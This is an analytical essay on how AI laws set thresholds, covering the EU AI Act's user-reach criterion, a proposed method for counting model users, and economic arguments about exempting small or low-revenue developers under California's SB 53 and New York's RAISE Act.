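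The Commission bases its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its test results. Another criterion is training compute, which the Commission can infer from estimated training cost, training time and energy use. Cost therefore has a much smaller role here than in SB 1047. The annex sets no threshold in euros, a low cost doesn't exempt a model, and the Commission would mainly need to know the cost when it doesn't know the compute.

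Two criteria concern users. The first is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

A model that passes 10,000 business users meets the criterion on market impact, but it isn't automatically designated. The Act's Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, and under Article 52 the Commission "may" designate a model but doesn't have to. By contrast, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and has the extra duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

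If 10,000 business users were enough for designation, the Act could cover a great many models. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about one in 3,000. The wording also includes businesses that can use the model but don't. On a literal reading, a cloud company with 10,000 registered EU customers makes every model in its catalogue available to 10,000 business users, including models that hardly anyone chooses. A freely downloadable model might have 50,000 business users and still miss the threshold because none of them are registered.

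It isn't certain that the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer of a popular but mediocre model could argue that the model can't, by definition, pose systemic risk. But Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, and the recital treats a significant market impact due to reach as sufficient. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also includes less advanced models with an equivalent impact among those that pose systemic risk. The broader reading is probably right, because otherwise the word "impact" in Article 51 would add nothing, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

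As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model on the basis of reach, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The August decision based on ChatGPT's user numbers concerned a service under the DSA, not a model under the AI Act.

The system for finding such models is also new. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a risky model held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that the Commission sent its first formal information requests to model developers on 29 August. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, and Mondaq mentions no questions about user numbers. Developers don't have to volunteer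 those numbers either, because the duty to notify depends on compute.

### The Joint Research Centre's method

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for counting a model's users. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

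They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model by sending it something and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote or whose email passes through a spam filter built on the model. The DSA's count for platforms is broader, since it includes people who only view a site's content.

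Röttger and colleagues chose the narrow definition because counting indirect exposure could mean counting every internet user as reached by the major models. That is a good practical reason, but the narrow definition makes reach a poor measure of harms that spread through other people's work. For example, a politically slanted model that 2,000 journalists use has a reach of 2,000, no matter how many people read their articles.

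The method uses a different count for each way of accessing a model. One way is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In each case, a user counts only after sending more than N requests to that model within a set period, such as a month.

| Access | What the host counts each month | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app with accounts | Registered users with more than N requests | Small, since one account is usually one person |
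| Website or app without accounts | Internet addresses with more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Customers with more than N requests | One customer may serve millions of people |

Every organisation that lets people use the model would report its own figures, whether or not it developed the model. A cloud company that runs Meta's open models would report, and so would the company behind an app built on Anthropic's models. An authority would then add up the figures for each model every month and compare the total with a threshold.

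Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would exempt small hosts and leave hundreds to report. They suggest that reach might matter only when a model has millions of users. They propose collecting reports for several months before setting exact thresholds, because nobody knows how many hosts there are or how many people use each model.

The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports, which is a serious gap. Mondaq describes the Commission's power to request information about models as applying to their providers. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A company that hosts or builds on someone else's model usually isn't its provider. The Commission might therefore get figures from the developer but not from the apps where most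 people use the model.

### Why the study rejects easier measures

Download counts are public, but one download can serve a million people or nobody. The counts also don't show how many people in the EU used the model last month or whether use has since fallen. Röttger and colleagues reject "likes" on model-sharing sites, search volume, press coverage and academic citations for the same reason. Closed models have no download counts, and some of the other measures are easy to manipulate.

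Surveys wouldn't depend on companies' cooperation, but most people don't know which model they are using. They may know that they use ChatGPT but not which version. An authority would also need large, representative samples across the EU, and Röttger and colleagues think it would have to repeat the survey as often as once a month.

They also reject using revenue or number of employees to decide which hosts must report, because a small company can serve many users. A free app with three employees and no income could have a million users, and leaving it out would lower the count for the model it uses.

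Even data from an API can give a misleading count of users. The number of access keys is a bad measure because one customer can create many keys and use each for several models. The number of requests is also a bad measure because one customer can send millions.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of a model called Hazel offers it through its own chatbot, which 3 million people in the EU use each month. The developer also sells API access to 200 EU businesses. One of them runs a travel app with 5 million monthly users, all of whom put questions to Hazel. Of those people, 1 million also use the chatbot. Leaving aside the other 199 businesses, Hazel has 7 million users, because people who use both the app and the chatbot are counted once.

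| Who reports | Count | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 3,000,200 | Misses the 4 million people who use only the travel app |
| The developer and the travel app | 8,000,200 | Counts 1 million people twice |

The developer's report leaves out more than half of Hazel's users because it counts the travel company as a single customer. Adding the app's report includes the missing users but counts some users twice.

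Röttger and colleagues think double counting would have a negligible effect. That is true of the travel company itself, which adds only one to the total as an API customer, but it may not be true of people who use both the chatbot and the app. Hazel would have 8 million users if nobody used both, and 5 million if every chatbot user also used the app. The two companies' reports would add up to 8 million in either case, so with a threshold of 7.5 million, Hazel could be counted as above the threshold when its real number of users was below it. To remove the duplicates, the companies would have to compare customer lists, which would mean sharing a lot of personal data for a slightly more accurate count.

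The exemption for small hosts can cause another undercount. If each of the other 199 businesses runs an app with 4,000 users, and hosts report only when they have more than 5,000 users, the total leaves out up to 796,000 people.

The choice of N can matter more than either error. Suppose people use the two services this often:

| Requests in a month | Chatbot users | Travel app users |
|---|---|---|
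| 1 or 2 | 600,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 to 10 | 900,000 | 2,000,000 |
| More than 10 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Leaving aside the API customers, Hazel has 8 million users if everyone who sends at least one request counts. If N is 2, so that only people who send more than two requests count, the total falls to 5.4 million. If N is 10, it is 2.5 million. A threshold of 5 million would therefore cover Hazel if N is 2 but not if it is 10. Röttger and colleagues recommend setting N above 1, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

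A high N also excludes people who divide their use between services. If N is 10, someone who sends eight requests through the chatbot and eight through the travel app counts in neither total, despite sending Hazel sixteen. The totals also depend on what counts as a request. The travel app might send Hazel three requests to answer one question, one each to interpret the question, compare flights and write the reply. Its users would then pass N after far fewer questions than the chatbot's users.

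Hazel has 200 business customers, far below the 10,000 in Annex XIII, so the Act doesn't presume that it has a high market impact, even though millions of people use it. The Commission could still consider registered end-users, but it is unclear whether the app's 5 million users would count, since they registered with the travel company and not with Hazel's developer.

### Open models that people run themselves

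The method works for an open model as long as some organisation hosts it. Röttger and colleagues want to include private hosting by companies, so a bank that runs an open model on its own servers for 30,000 employees would have to report them as users. They leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because they expect these users to add little to a total in the millions and consider it impractical to make them report.

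That is reasonable for hobbyists but not for models that come installed on a device. A phone maker could put an open model on 20 million phones in the EU, where it would answer questions without contacting a server. The phone maker would be a host in the study's sense because it offers the model to the public, but it could count users only if the phones sent back usage data. Running a model on the phone protects privacy partly because the phone doesn't have to send such data.

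According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A thousand lightly customised copies might therefore count as the same model, but a host would have to know which original its copy came from and report the copy under the original's name.

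If the total led to a designation, the duties would fall mainly on the original developer, which might have no contact with any of the hosts and couldn't withdraw the copies. The developer would also lose the exemptions from documentation duties that the Act gives to some free and open-source models. A small laboratory could face these duties because other companies had made its model popular.

### Moving users to a new version

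Röttger and colleagues would count users separately for each model, and they give a dated version of GPT-4o as an example of a model. Suppose the threshold is 5 million users and one version has 6 million. If the developer moves half of them to a version with a new name, each version has 3 million users and both are below the threshold, although the people and the product are the same.

The European Commission's guidelines would prevent the simplest form of this. They treat everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Two versions that share an initial run would therefore count as one model with 6 million users, whatever the developer called them. Applying this rule would require hosts to report the initial run behind each version, which they may not know.

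The user count for a model from a new initial training run starts at zero. Developers regularly replace models for ordinary commercial reasons, so designation could come too late even if no one is trying to avoid it. If designating a model took eleven months, as it did for ChatGPT under the DSA, many users might already have moved to a successor that would need its own designation. One solution would be for the successor to inherit the status automatically when it replaces a designated model in the same product.

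Röttger and colleagues want monthly figures partly to show when a model's use has fallen below the threshold. But under Article 52, a developer must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reassess it, so a model that lost most of its users in the second month could stay designated for at least four more months.

### Harms from wide use

A count of users is most useful for harms that depend on how many people use a model. Röttger and colleagues describe how a model's answers influence what people know and believe, and how small effects on individuals can add up. A political slant that makes little difference to any one user could shift public debate if it reaches millions. Their other examples are gender and racial stereotypes, a bias towards American culture, and false information on subjects such as climate change.

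These harms differ from those that motivate most compute thresholds. A model doesn't have to be advanced to be biased, and the harm comes from ordinary use, whereas the danger from an advanced model often involves deliberate misuse. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think wide use is almost certainly causing harm now. They give no measurements of how far any model has changed its users' opinions, so the size of these harms remains uncertain.

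Even if the harm grows with the number of users, a user threshold applied to each model separately can miss much of it. Suppose a slanted model changes the vote of one user in 1,000. With 7 million users, it changes 7,000 votes. Seven models with 1 million users each and the same slant would also change 7,000 votes, but a threshold of 5 million would cover none of them. Models could easily share a slant, because developers train them on much of the same text. Röttger and colleagues leave out the effects of AI use in general, on the grounds that the Act regulates specific models.

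User counts also leave out where people use a model. A model that advises 500 hospitals may have few users and still do great harm if it makes the same mistake in every hospital. Measuring that risk would require information about how the model is used as well as how many people send it requests.

### Whether the triggered duties fit

The developer of a model designated for its reach would have the same duties as the developer of one designated for its capability. The European Commission lists these duties as testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Developers first carried out these tasks for the most advanced models, and some of the tasks do little about political bias.

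| Duty | Use against a dangerous capability | Use against bias in a popular model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming | Finds ways to make the model give dangerous help | Limited, because the bias appears in answers to ordinary questions |
| Protecting the model from theft | Keeps the capability from criminals and hostile states | Little, except to stop an intruder from adding a bias |
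| Reporting serious incidents | Alerts the authorities to an attack or accident | Little, because a gradual shift in opinion has no single incident |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Covers the capability and its safeguards | Good, if the developer includes bias |

Red-teamers might try hundreds of unusual prompts to see whether any gets past a model's safeguards. To find a political slant, testers would instead ask the model ordinary questions about parties and policies in all the EU's languages and look for a pattern across thousands of answers. The Act's testing duty is broad enough to include this, but its explicit mention of adversarial testing points developers towards red-teaming. Protecting the weights would achieve even less if the popular model were open, because anyone could already download them.

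The duty to assess and reduce risks fits much better. The European Commission includes risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks, and its 2024 answers mention discrimination and disinformation at scale. Whether a developer looks for these risks depends partly on the Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Röttger and colleagues found that all four risks singled out in the code's third draft came from advanced capabilities. The draft included risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination only in a list of others that developers might consider.

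They concluded that the draft's duties seemed to fit harms from wide use, because most were general enough to apply to any risk. This shows only that a developer could add bias tests to its risk report. Under that draft, the developer of a popular, outdated model could have spent most of its effort assessing the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, which the model was too weak to help with, and covered bias in a few paragraphs.

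Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach criterion could burden more developers, draw attention away from advanced capabilities and require a regulator with expertise in both kinds of risk. Separate duties for reach and capability would reduce the first two problems. A developer designated only for reach might have to publish regular bias tests and give researchers access to the model, but not meet the security standards meant for the most capable models.

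The DSA's duties are closer to this, but it counts each service's users separately. Hazel's chatbot and the travel app would each still be far below its threshold of 45 million users if they were five times as popular. A bias in Hazel would affect the users of both, and only its developer could correct it for all of them at once.

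## Selecting for risk or for ability to pay

Legislators exempt small companies because these companies may cause less harm or may be unable to afford the fixed costs of compliance, such as the cost of writing a safety plan. In most industries, both reasons apply to the same companies. A café serves fewer people than a restaurant chain, so unsafe food there would make fewer people ill, and it has fewer sales to cover the cost of hygiene paperwork. A size exemption then serves both purposes, and legislators don't have to decide which matters more.

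Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* bases its economic analysis of small-business exemptions on the claims that fixed compliance costs favour larger firms and that the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow with its size. The claim about benefits is doubtful for frontier AI, because a frontier model from Birch, the hypothetical laboratory with $20 million in sales, might do as much damage as one from a far richer company.

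### Kaplow's test for an exemption

Kaplow (2017) argues in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that the law should cover a firm if its profits, minus the harm it does to others, are higher with regulation than without it. If the firm would produce the same amount either way, a duty is worth imposing when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

Let q be the firm's output, K the fixed cost of the duty, k its extra cost per unit of output, and Δh the harm it prevents per unit. The duty is worth imposing if:

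**Δh × q > K + k × q**

As long as Δh is larger than k, this gives a minimum size:

**q > K ÷ (Δh − k)**

The cut-off exists only because of the fixed cost K. If K were zero, the duty would be worth imposing on every firm or on none. The firm's wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a revenue test fits the rule only where revenue is a good proxy for q.

### Illustration 1: harm that grows with users

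Suppose a law makes chatbot companies test for biased answers and correct them. Using invented figures, say the tests cost a company $2 million a year, handling complaints costs 10 cents per user, and the duty prevents harm worth 50 cents per user. Each user then adds a net benefit of 40 cents, so the benefits equal the costs at 5 million users ($2 million ÷ $0.40), which is the cut-off.

| Users | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
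|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.5 million | $2.1 million | −$1.6 million |
| 5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 0 |
| 20 million | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |

Here a user-count test follows directly from the rule. The smallest service does little harm and pays the most per user to comply, and both are reasons to exempt it.

A revenue test would work only if every company earned about the same per user. At $20 per user a year, the service with 20 million users earns $400 million. SB 53's $500 million threshold would exempt it, even though the duty's benefits would exceed its cost by $6 million. If the same service were free, almost any revenue threshold would exempt it.

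### Illustration 2: harm from one stolen model

Now suppose Birch and its competitor Alder, which has $5 billion in revenue, each have a model that could help a thief cause $10 billion in damage. Each company faces a 1 in 500 chance per year of such a theft, and a security programme costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The programme would prevent an expected $10 million of harm a year at either company, so the rule supports requiring it at both, even though Alder's revenue is 250 times Birch's.

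The result depends on how dangerous the model is. If the worst outcome were $1 billion in damage, the lowest property loss that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, the programme would prevent only $1 million of expected harm and wouldn't be worth its cost at either company. Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, but better figures would only help to sort models by danger. Revenue would matter if thieves were less likely to succeed against small developers. A small laboratory has fewer employees to bribe but probably also has weaker security, so it isn't obvious whether stealing from it would be harder or easier.

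Thieves can also steal a model before its release. New York's law applies to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On that description, the law would not cover a laboratory that had a model on its server but had released nothing in New York.

The $5 million security programme would cost Birch less than 1% of the $600 million it spends on research each year. This weakens the case for exempting Birch on the grounds that the programme would take a quarter of its revenue, compared with a thousandth of Alder's.

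### When firms shrink to escape a duty

The simple rule rests on the assumption that firms don't react to the threshold. Kaplow drops that assumption and finds, surprisingly, that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify exempting more firms.

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $30 million before paying $10 million for compliance, which leaves $20 million. If it cut its sales to the exemption line, it would make $20 million and pay nothing for compliance. The two options are equally profitable, so if the line were slightly higher, the firm would earn more by shrinking. Society would then save $10 million in compliance costs and lose $10 million in profit from lost sales. These cancel out, so the net effect depends only on the change in harm. The exempt firm does more harm per sale but makes fewer sales, so total harm could rise or fall.

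Compliance costs still matter indirectly, because they affect which firms are close to shrinking, but Kaplow finds that their overall effect can be to raise or lower the best exemption. In some cases it is best to have no exemption, however expensive compliance is.

In Kaplow's model, harm depends on output, so a firm that shrinks to avoid regulation at least does less harm. A frontier developer that cut its revenue from $520 million to $500 million would still have the same model on its servers. If the danger were that someone might steal the model, lower sales would barely reduce the harm, and the developer would have fewer duties to protect the model. Cutting revenue to stay under a threshold is therefore worse when the harm comes from theft than when it comes from pollution or the similar activities Kaplow mostly has in mind.

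### What compliance costs

Published estimates of what frontier AI laws cost developers are few and weak. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own expenses, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules, and there appears to be no published figure for developers. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk uses include screening job applicants. The estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover the cost of those rules.

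Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work it would require. He describes the method in AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, where he argues that supporters of AI safety laws tend to play down the costs. A chatbot-generated page with the same kind of estimate, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, gives 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 in each later year. It is unclear whether the page is Rinehart's. It carries a warning that its content is unverified, and its estimate appears to be based on the bill before amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

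Rinehart himself calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, which tested language models' estimates on privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. His accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. A copy of the post, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, reports that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates. His later article on the RAISE Act says they often produced similar figures, with higher ongoing costs. The test compared the models' forecasts with official forecasts, so it couldn't show whether the models were close to what companies actually spend.

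According to AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, California's State Controller's Office expected to spend about $3.6 million from 2025 to 2028, or around $1 million a year, on complying with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The estimate included five to seven security staff at the start. The bill's duties differ from the RAISE Act's, so this is only a rough check, but the sum is in the same range as the cost of the RAISE Act hours at a lawyer's hourly rate.

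The estimates are poor but good enough to compare with training costs. The table uses the $192 million that a 10^26 FLOP run costs at October's H100 price and the $24 million it might cost six years later. The hourly rates are assumptions.

| First-year compliance | Cost | Share of a $192 million run | Share of a $24 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 hours at $200 | $560,000 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 2,800 hours at $500 | $1.4 million | 0.7% | 6% |
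| 28,000 hours at $500 | $14 million | 7% | 58% |

A developer that can pay for a 10^26 run today can therefore afford duties like these, even if the chatbot's estimate is ten times too low. The argument from ability to pay gets stronger as computing gets cheaper, because lawyers and safety staff won't get cheaper as fast. It would also be stronger for a law with expensive audits, such as Illinois's, which the RAISE Act estimate doesn't cover.

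Compliance also takes staff time. At 1,800 working hours a year, 2,800 hours is about one and a half full-time jobs. In a laboratory of 30 people, that is 5% of the staff, and the people who understand the model well enough to assess its risks are probably the ones training it. This is a fair reason to give a small laboratory more time or a simpler form, but a weak reason to exempt it from assessing the model.

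Fines are also small compared with the cost of the training run. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments cut New York's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. At $500 an hour for compliance work, the first year could cost more than the fine for a first violation.

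### The argument over small developers

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wanted changes. Several of these five groups have giant technology companies as members, so their positions aren't simply those of start-ups.

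The same is true of the campaign against the RAISE Act. AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, a page on a news aggregator, describes a political fund of more than $100 million that planned to spend millions opposing the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The bill's original spending test exempted nearly every start-up.

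Small developers could still have been affected indirectly. The AI Alliance, an industry group that campaigned against the bill, argued that it would limit access to American AI models and threaten open-source work in New York. If a large developer stopped releasing its models there, start-ups that build on them would suffer. Exempting small developers wouldn't prevent this, because it would result from the duties on large ones.

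The direct case for an exemption is that compliance programmes are expensive, and if only established companies can afford them, the law protects those companies from competition. In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson accepts that this is a practical argument, but warns that a revenue threshold can reduce the number of challengers that grow large enough to compete with the leaders, because growing past it brings extra duties.

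Chilson mainly objects that the exemption contradicts the bill's purpose. If the danger comes from a model's capabilities, a 10^26 FLOP model is just as dangerous when a start-up with low revenue trains it. Chilson thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens on companies of any size outweigh its benefits, so he would rather regulate nobody than extend the law to start-ups. Someone who takes the risks more seriously can accept his argument about the exemption and conclude that the law should cover start-ups too.

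The legislature partly conceded the point when it accepted that smaller companies' models might need further legislation one day. Another finding in AGORA's copy of SB 53 gives the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which describes companies that are both small and behind. The compute threshold already spares most of them, because a company well behind the frontier is unlikely to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. The revenue test also reduces the duties of small companies that have reached the threshold, but that finding gives no reason to spare those at the frontier.

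Chilson attributes the exemption to coalition-building by the bill's author, and advises companies that rely on it to expect it to narrow. The bargaining behind the $500 million figure is consistent with that explanation. A compromise can be worth making if the alternative is no law, but it isn't evidence that low-revenue developers are safer.

### Developers too poor to pay for harm

Another argument favours regulating poor companies more strictly than rich ones. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies whose assets are too small to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. Such a person has too little reason to be careful or to avoid a risky activity altogether.

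Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $2 million safety measure would reduce that chance to 1%. The measure prevents an expected $10 million of harm, so it is worth buying. Whether a developer buys it depends on the developer's assets and the liability rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, in this case by not buying the measure.

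| Developer's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence | Does it spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| $150 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | Only under negligence |
| $5 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |

The savings are larger under negligence because buying the measure removes all of the developer's liability, whereas under strict liability it only halves the chance of having to pay. This matches Shavell's finding that the problem is less severe under negligence. The poorest developer does not buy the measure under either rule.

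A law requiring the measure would prevent $10 million of expected harm at the poorest developer but change nothing at the richest, which would buy the measure anyway. Exempting small companies therefore removes the duty where it would do the most good. Kaplow finds it ironic that regulators often exempt small firms, since the difficulty of making those firms pay is a standard reason for regulation. He also cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability.

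The argument applies less neatly to AI than to a chemical plant. A developer's ability to pay depends on its assets and insurance, which revenue doesn't measure, so a well-funded laboratory without sales might be able to pay for $1 billion in damage. An engineered pandemic could cause losses greater than any developer's assets, so Alder too would have less reason to take care than it should. The richest developer in the table buys the measure only because it expects a court to hold it responsible. SB 53 doesn't make developers pay for the harm their models do, and it is uncertain whether ordinary liability law would when a criminal misuses a model. If courts rarely made developers pay, rich and poor developers would both need regulation.

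Besides regulation, Shavell considers requiring companies by law to carry liability insurance, which makes them pay for the expected harm in advance. This works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has no reason to take care, and the requirement can make accidents more likely. This could happen with AI laboratories, because insurers have little experience of judging their security.

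Regulators could also require a minimum amount of assets, which reverses a small-company exemption by letting only rich companies do the risky work. Shavell considers this crude. A plant might have expected losses of $100,000 but a worst case of several million dollars, and an asset rule would shut out an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he again warned that such requirements can keep low-asset parties out of activities they ought to be able to pursue. For AI, a minimum-asset rule would also protect established developers from competition, which is what start-ups fear.

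Direct safety rules avoid these problems, but they work only as well as the regulator understands what makes a model safe. A developer that follows them also doesn't pay for any harm its models still cause.

### Tiers, competition and scarce staff

One reply to Shavell's argument is that a legislature can impose lighter duties on smaller firms instead of choosing between full duties and none. According to AcaWiki's summary of Bradford's paper, *Does Size Matter?*, lighter duties can be efficient in the same way as exemptions. Kaplow's rule leads to the same idea if a legislature applies it to each duty separately, because duties with higher fixed costs then have higher cut-offs.

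SB 53 has two tiers of this kind, but it doesn't divide the duties by cost alone. Publishing a summary of a risk assessment would cost little for any developer that had done one, but only large developers have to do it. A legislature that wanted low-cost duties for small developers could ask them for a two-page summary of the same tests.

Competition is a better reason for leniency than a developer's inability to pay. A new frontier developer can bring lower prices and reduce customers' dependence on a few companies, effects that Kaplow deliberately leaves out of his model. There is also some evidence that compliance is harder on growing firms. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites research by Trebbi and Zhang, who found that compliance's share of labour costs rises until a firm has about 500 employees,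 when it is 40% to 50% higher than at the smallest firms, and then falls.

This may be partly because existing exemptions keep costs low for the smallest firms. The figures cover regulation in general, and many 500-person firms have far less money per employee than a frontier laboratory. Still, the figures suggest that a company losing several exemptions at once could struggle. But where a duty prevents more harm than it costs, a government can help new competitors without waiving it, for example by paying part of a small developer's first audit or offering free testing at a public institute.

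The last reply is that regulators can read only so many reports. Kaplow assumes that supervision costs the government nothing, or that the government charges firms for it. If staff are scarce and firms aren't charged for their time, each additional developer takes attention from the others, and a regulator would reasonably start with the most dangerous models rather than the developers with the highest revenue. With so few frontier developers, exempting the poorer ones saves little work now. It could save much more once hundreds of companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, but raising the compute threshold would also reduce the workload, without sorting companies by revenue.

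### Matching duties to measures

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to match a threshold to a law's purpose and to be ready to replace the measure as well as update the number. Laws such as SB 53 use one set of thresholds for duties with quite different aims, although different thresholds suit different duties.

Incident reporting costs a developer little unless something goes wrong, so its cut-off under Kaplow's rule is close to zero. A short deadline raises the fixed cost somewhat, because somebody has to be available to judge each incident. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Even so, both states rightly require reports from every frontier developer.

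The more a thief could do with a model's weights, the more important it is to protect them. Capability is therefore the natural measure, and compute can be used instead until there are test results. A duty to protect weights makes no sense for a model that the developer has already released for free download.

Audits are the hardest case because they are expensive enough that a company's ability to pay matters. Research spending is a better trigger for them than revenue, because a company that does more research has more for an auditor to check as well as more money. Revenue is more useful for setting the size of fines and supervision fees than for deciding who has to be careful.

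| Duty | Best-fitting measure | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Compute threshold | A developer knows before training that it needs one, and writing it costs little next to the run | Misses small models with dangerous abilities |
| Independent audits | Compute threshold "and" yearly AI research spending | Spending reflects both the work to audit and the means to pay | Developers can relabel research as other work |
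| Incident reports | Compute threshold, with no size test | Costs little unless an incident happens | Misses incidents involving smaller models |
| Weight security | Capability tests, with compute standing in until results exist | The damage from theft depends on what the model can do | Tests can miss an ability |
| Bias testing | Number of users of the model across all services | The harm grows with use | No authority yet collects such a count |
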